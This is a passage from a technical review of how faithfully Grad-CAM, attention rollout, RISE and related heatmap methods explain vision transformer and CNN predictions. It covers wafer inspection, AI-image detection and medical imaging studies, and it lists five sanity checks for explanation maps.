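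Asare and colleagues also concluded that rollout was significantly more faithful than Grad-CAM. They subtracted deletion AUC from insertion AUC, which gave −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM (p = 0.038). But a faithful map should give a positive difference, and a random pixel order would score about zero if both tests replaced pixels in the same way. The negative scores are therefore weak evidence that either map was faithful.

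Rollout also covers only the transformer layers, and the network may not rely on them much. When the researchers retrained it without these layers, its agreement with the expert outlines changed from 0.804 to 0.808 on the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap similar to IoU, and the difference was not statistically significant. The convolutional part can bypass the transformer layers and send information directly to the decoder, and rollout can't show that information.

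### Five tests before trusting a map

These tests take a few minutes and are most useful in this order, because a failure in an early test can make the later ones meaningless.

1. Measure the gradient at the target tensor, with separate totals for patches and special tokens. Stop if the gradient is missing or if it is zero at every patch. For a method that uses attention gradients, do this for every layer's matrix. Plain rollout doesn't need this test.

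2. Add up the rows of every attention matrix. Each should sum to one, and so should the [CLS] row of the finished rollout before removing any tokens. For a model with a causal mask, also check that all weights on later tokens are zero, since the Llama 2 matrix would have passed the row-sum test alone.

3. Count the tokens and subtract the number of cells in the patch grid. For 201 tokens and a 14 by 14 grid, the difference is 5, which should match the number of special tokens in the model's configuration. Their position in the sequence matters too, because the right number of tokens removed from the wrong end still shifts the map.

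4. Plant an object at a known place. It is best to start without the network, by replacing the token scores with zeros and a single 1. With five special tokens at the front, the patch in row 3, column 10 is token 43. The finished picture should be hot 144 to 160 pixels from the left and 32 to 48 pixels from the top. If the program has skipped only one token, the spot appears in column 14, and if it has swapped the axes, the spot appears in row 10, column 3. A photograph that isn't square also tests the crop. After that, paste a real object onto a plain background away from the centre, and check that covering it lowers the class score. If it does, a class-specific map should highlight it.

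5. Shift the input by the width of one cell, which is 16 pixels for ViT-B/16. The hot region should move by about one cell, although position vectors and the edges of the image can cause small differences. Similarity between the two maps isn't enough. In the wafer-inspection paper, Grad-CAM on the ResNet highlighted nearly the same upper-left area for every wafer, and such a map would score high on similarity because it ignores the input. If the map doesn't move but the planted 1 appeared in the right place, the cause lies in the network or in the explanation method, not in the code that draws the grid.

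## Experiments that compare the methods across architectures

Neither Grad-CAM nor attention rollout works better on transformers in every experiment. Rollout did better on wafer maps and on a detector of AI-generated images, while Grad-CAM did better on breast MRI scans. Most of these studies changed the network, the version of each method or the removal procedure at the same time, so few of their scores show the effect of the architecture alone.

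### Wafer maps: rollout ahead of Grad-CAM

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares four networks that sort maps of semiconductor wafers into nine classes, such as defective chips forming a ring or a scratch. The researchers trained each network three times from different random starts and tested heatmaps on 198 images per run. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three. In the main deletion test, they set the pixels with the highest heatmap values to zero, the value that marks the background of a wafer map.

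The second column below averages the three runs, and the other columns come from one run of each network. All values are deletion AUCs, so lower is better.

| Network and method | Pixels set to zero | Random order | RISE | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
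| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

In the zero test, rollout's worst run (0.223) beat Grad-CAM's best (0.413). ViT-Tiny's accuracy, the lowest of the four networks, doesn't explain the gap. On the 140 images that all four classified correctly, rollout scored 0.216 and Grad-CAM at least 0.452.

Grad-CAM did about as well as random order on both convolutional networks. This is surprising for the ResNet, where Grad-CAM equals CAM because the network averages its final grid. Low resolution is a likely cause. A standard ResNet-18 shrinks a 64-pixel image to a 2 by 2 grid, whereas ViT-Tiny has 16 by 16 patches. Four values can identify a quadrant of the wafer but not the pixels of a scratch, and each cell also depends on most of the image.

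The comparison therefore reflects the difference between coarse and fine maps as much as the difference between Grad-CAM and rollout. The researchers tried to control for this by applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, but those maps were probably blank.

### What RISE and blurring add

RISE uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture. With $N$ random masks $M_i$ that are 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it doesn't, and $f_c$ for the class probability, the map is

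$$S(x,y) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(\text{image} \odot M_i)\, M_i(x,y).$$

Suppose an image has two cells, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 if the first is visible and 0.1 if it isn't. Averaging over the four possible masks gives the first cell a score of (0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45 and the second a score of (0.1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.25. The second cell has no effect, but it scores above zero because it is often visible with the first. Rescaling the map removes this constant background.

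The wafer study ran RISE with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. RISE's deletion scores were between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks, so each network relied on pixels that a heatmap could find, and Grad-CAM missed them. Rollout missed many too, since RISE's score on ViT-Tiny was half of rollout's. RISE had an advantage because, like the deletion test, it hides pixels by setting them to zero. It also needed 4,000 runs of the network per image, while rollout needs one.

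When the researchers blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, both convolutional networks moved ahead of both transformers. Only the ResNet's lead was clear, because the other three scores were within 0.02 of each other. The researchers suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, which penalises a map that marks the cluster precisely. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They reported random-order scores only for the test that set pixels to zero, so we can't tell whether any of the four maps beat chance when pixels were blurred.

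### Does the readout decide which method works?

The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM suits networks that keep a spatial grid up to the readout, whether they use convolutions or attention. They test this on Swin because it is a transformer that averages over a spatial grid.

The wafer results barely support this. In the run with a random baseline, Swin's Grad-CAM had a deletion AUC of 0.440 against 0.475 for random order, and an insertion AUC of 0.448 against 0.453. The researchers didn't try rollout on Swin, so the scores can't show that Grad-CAM suits it better than rollout does. They also used the final stage's output as the target layer. In a standard Swin, this comes before the last layer normalisation, so it isn't the tensor at which Grad-CAM equals CAM.

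Further evidence comes from MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products. Here the four networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to separate good products from defective ones. The test used 200 defective products and one run of each network.

| Network and method | Deletion | RISE deletion | Insertion | RISE insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
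| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

On deletion, Grad-CAM beat RISE on the three networks with a grid, and rollout lost to RISE on ViT-Tiny. The researchers read this as a sign that Swin behaves like the convolutional networks. But on insertion, the results nearly reversed. RISE beat Grad-CAM on the ResNet and Swin, and rollout beat RISE on ViT-Tiny.

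The deletion pattern also depends on the grid size of RISE's masks. With a 16 by 16 grid, RISE's deletion AUC on ViT-Tiny rose from 0.656 to 0.989, though the second figure comes from 50 images instead of 200. At that setting, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM or rollout on all four networks, and Swin and ViT-Tiny showed the same pattern.

The derivation for average pooling supports the researchers' claim about Grad-CAM better than these experiments do. A better test would be to train the same transformer twice, once with a [CLS] readout and once with averaged patches, and apply both Grad-CAM and attention rollout to each.

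### AI-image detection: maps against controls that ignore the detector

Kuturin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same transformer, which avoids the main problem of the wafer study. Their detector passes an image through a frozen Vision Transformer with attention pooling, and a small trained network classifies the image as AI-generated or not. They tested heatmaps on 200 photographs with a local AI edit and on 60 fully generated images.

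The experiment included three controls made without using the detector: random noise, a bright spot in the centre, and the outlines in the photograph. A map that can't beat these controls gives no evidence that it shows what the detector used. Beating them is only a minimum requirement, since a map can do better than noise and still rank most of the image incorrectly.

To measure faithfulness, they blurred cells in order of importance and averaged the drop in the detector's score. They then subtracted the drop for a random map of the same photograph, so a positive number means the map did better than a random one. They again measured localisation with pixel AP. Occlusion blurs one patch at a time and uses the drop in the score as that patch's value in the heatmap.

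| Map | Advantage, edited photographs | Advantage, generated images | Pixel AP, edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.065 | −0.032 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 |
| Always the centre | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
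| Outlines | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

RISE had advantages of 0.177 and 0.106, but almost none of its maps for edited photographs had positive values, so its pixel AP means little. Twelve of the seventeen maps compared with the random one clearly beat it on edited photographs, and eight did on generated images. Rollout came third on both sets. On edited photographs, its 95% interval of 0.126 to 0.197 overlaps those of RISE and occlusion, so the order of the top three isn't settled.

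No variant of Grad-CAM clearly beat random on either set, and ordinary Grad-CAM was clearly worse than random on generated images. Attention pooling may be part of the reason, because Grad-CAM averages away the pooling weights. A method that Kuturin and colleagues designed for attention pooling keeps the weights. It multiplies each patch's contribution to the pooled vector by the gradient of the score, and it beat random on both sets, by 0.045 and 0.052. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each patch and also failed to beat random.

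This experiment is good evidence that rollout was more faithful than Grad-CAM on this detector. The blur test probably favours occlusion, which uses blurring to build its map, but neither rollout nor Grad-CAM has that advantage.

### The same maps on a weaker detector

The early version of the detector missed nearly all the edits. On 100 edited photographs, no map was clearly better than random. Rollout's advantage over random was 0.24, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.56. On generated images, two of thirteen methods were clearly better than random. The researchers note that two successes in 26 comparisons across both sets of images is about what chance would produce.

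Kuturin and colleagues attribute the difference to the detector. If the score is strongly negative whatever the photograph shows, the maps explain an almost constant output, and removing patches reveals little about their ranking. The comparison on edited photographs isn't perfectly controlled, because the better detector was tested on twice as many photographs, and larger samples narrow the intervals. But both detectors were tested on 60 generated images, and the better one gave clear results more often there too.

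With the weaker detector, they also tested replacing patches with their mean colour instead of blurring them. For a method that removes one connected region at a time, the average advantage over random was −0.755 with blurring and 2.359 with mean colour, but neither average was clearly different from zero. A few extreme cases produced the high mean-colour average. The median was −0.077, and the method beat random on only 53 of 120 photographs. The researchers didn't repeat the mean-colour test with the better detector, so rollout's lead there was measured only with blurring.

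### Blood cells and breast ultrasound

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout and favoured Grad-CAM. Gradient attention rollout multiplies attention by its gradients before combining the layers and, unlike plain rollout, gives a different map for each class. They fine-tuned four transformers, including DINO, a Vision Transformer first trained without labels, to recognise eight types of blood cell and to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant.

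Each cell of the table gives Grad-CAM's score first and gradient rollout's second.

| Network | Blood cells, deletion | Blood cells, insertion | Ultrasound, deletion | Ultrasound, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| DINO (ViT-Small) | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
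| Swin-Tiny | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

In Barekatain and Glocker's table, Grad-CAM won six of the eight insertion comparisons, tied one and lost one. The deletion comparisons split evenly, with gradient rollout scoring better for ViT and Swin on both datasets. These results don't support their conclusion that Grad-CAM consistently did better on every architecture.

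These results also don't fit a simple rule based on the readout. ViT, DeiT and DINO normally all classify from [CLS], yet gradient rollout scored best on deletion for ViT and Grad-CAM scored best for the other two. Swin averages a grid, which should suit Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM had its worst deletion score on Swin. The networks also differ in size and pretraining, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

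It also has no random-order baseline. A network whose confidence falls quickly when any patches are removed would have a low deletion AUC even with a poor heatmap. This could explain DINO's low deletion scores, which Barekatain and Glocker take as a sign that Grad-CAM explains DINO especially well.

### Breast MRI: how much class information matters

Poolpol and colleagues included plain rollout, gradient rollout and a random baseline in their tests on breast MRI scans. In their network, a Vision Transformer analyses each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. The network correctly classified 57% of 116 test samples as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. For plain rollout, they weighted each slice's map by the attention that slice received from the second transformer.

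Rollout can't distinguish classes, so the researchers also made versions of the other methods without class information by averaging the maps for the three classes and using absolute gradients in place of the ReLU. The scores below come from the test that blocks patches inside the attention computation, with the deletion score before the insertion score.

| Method | With class information | Without class information |
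|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 / 0.637 | 0.475 / 0.528 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 / 0.621 | 0.409 / 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 / 0.583 | 0.421 / 0.568 |
| Plain rollout | Not available | 0.413 / 0.565 |

Random order scored 0.512 on deletion and 0.505 on insertion. Ordinary Grad-CAM beat plain rollout on both tests, but it fell behind without class information. Much of its lead may therefore come from using class information. The evidence is only suggestive, because absolute gradients also change how Grad-CAM combines channels, so that a channel that counts against a class adds heat instead of removing it.

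HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, even though it avoids the averaging that can put patches in the wrong order. This may be because uncorrected gradients in a transformer can badly misstate each patch's contribution, as LibraGrad's results suggest.

### Chest X-rays: a transformer that averages its patches

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, compared heatmaps on a Vision Transformer that detects diseases in chest X-rays. The model averages its final patch tokens instead of using a [CLS] readout. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to those patch tokens, where every patch has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information.

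The researchers compared each map with areas that radiologists had marked for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and oedema (fluid in the lungs). For each X-ray, every method selected an area of the same size, which avoided having to choose a threshold. They adapted GAE to average over all patches.

| Map | IoU, effusion (87 X-rays) | IoU, oedema (58 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.251 | 0.322 |
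| GAE | 0.210 | 0.347 |
| LeGrad | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| AttnLRP | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Box in the centre | 0.085 | 0.235 |

Grad-CAM, GAE and LeGrad performed similarly on effusion, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead, and all three were far better than a box in the centre. GAE scored highest on oedema, where the gap to the centre box was much smaller. AttnLRP's low scores are weak evidence about the method in general, because only 48% of the effusion score and 17% of the oedema score reached the pixels in this implementation.

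The study shows that Grad-CAM can locate disease well on a transformer whose readout suits the method. It didn't test rollout, so it doesn't show that Grad-CAM locates disease better than rollout does. It measured how much the maps overlapped with the radiologists' marks, which isn't direct evidence that the maps are faithful to the model.

### Checks that randomise the network

Removal tests measure whether the highlighted patches affect the model's prediction. The parameter-randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues tests whether a map depends on the trained weights, and Grad-CAM passed it on a convolutional network.

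The check is less useful for ranking methods, because a useless map can pass it. Random noise generated from the network's weights would pass, since it would change completely whenever the weights did. The Grad-CAM maps in the wafer study are a more realistic example. They barely changed from wafer to wafer, but they highlighted a different area on the ResNet than on the DenseNet, so they depended on the network's weights and could pass the check.

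A correct map can also stay similar after randomisation, so high similarity doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights. Suppose a network with average pooling has two cells. Channel 1 has activations of 10 and 0 in those cells, and channel 2 has activations of 0 and 1. With trained weights of 2 and 1, the CAM values are 20 and 1. With random weights of 0.5 and 1.5, they are 5 and 1.5. Both maps split their network's score exactly, and the first cell has the higher value in both because its activation is so large.

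Rollout never uses the classifier's weights, so randomising only the classifier leaves its map unchanged. This confirms that the map doesn't depend on the class, but not that it is independent of the rest of the network.

Kuturin and colleagues used a narrower version of the check, retraining only the final part of the detector on shuffled labels and comparing the maps for ten images before and after. Gradient methods couldn't run in this version, and the researchers warn against treating a missing result as a pass. They didn't randomise the transformer's layers, so their check can't show whether rollout depends on the trained attention.

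### Why the studies disagree

"Grad-CAM on the last layer" can refer to different tensors. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) takes activations and gradients from the MLP in the last layer of a Vision Transformer, which gives a blank map if the classifier uses only [CLS]. Tredowicz and colleagues used an even later tensor in their X-ray network and got a good map because that network averages its patches. For an ImageNet network that uses [CLS], they moved the target to the input of the last layer. A low Grad-CAM score may therefore result from a poor choice of target layer.

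The removal procedure can hide real differences between maps. In the breast MRI study, black patches left every method close to random order, with deletion AUCs between 0.346 and 0.358. Black also lay outside the range of the test images, so the network may have reacted more to the strange input than to the missing evidence. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changed with the removal procedure, but the changes at the top mean little because their two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient rollout, never differed by more than 0.010. The change was larger in the wafer study, where rollout lost a lead of more than 0.2 when blurring replaced zeros.

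Measuring localisation can also lead to different conclusions from measuring faithfulness. ViT-Tiny's rollout maps had the worst deletion AUC on the industrial photographs but the highest IoU with the defects, at 0.244. Likewise, in the 2023 study of collapsed lungs, localisation was no better on the networks where Grad-CAM is exact.

Tredowicz and colleagues measured both properties on ImageNet photographs of beagles and school buses. Precision is the share of the selected area that lies inside a box around the object. The net change is how often the network's prediction changed when pixels from another photograph replaced that area, minus how often it changed when they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

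| Selected area | Precision, beagle | Net change, beagle | Precision, bus | Net change, bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 98.3% | 72 points | 96.5% | 74 points |
| GAE | 92.7% | 71 points | 82.5% | 43 points |
| AttnLRP | 90.1% | 88 points | 87.2% | 83 points |
| Disk in the centre | 95.7% | 24 points | 81.6% | 6 points |

For beagles, the disk had better precision than AttnLRP, but replacing the area AttnLRP selected changed the network's answer far more often than replacing the disk. The disk did well on precision because the boxes covered 72% of the average beagle photograph. With only 43 beagles and 49 buses, small differences between the methods mean little, but the gap between the disk and AttnLRP is large for both classes.

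Centre bias also varies with object size. The AI-detection study's own combination of region maps had almost the same overall pixel AP as a spot in the centre. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the combined map scored 0.336 and the centre spot 0.290. On the eight with the largest edits, the combined map scored 0.743 and the centre spot 0.925. Changing the mix of edit sizes could therefore change which map scores higher overall, even if the detector and both maps stayed the same.
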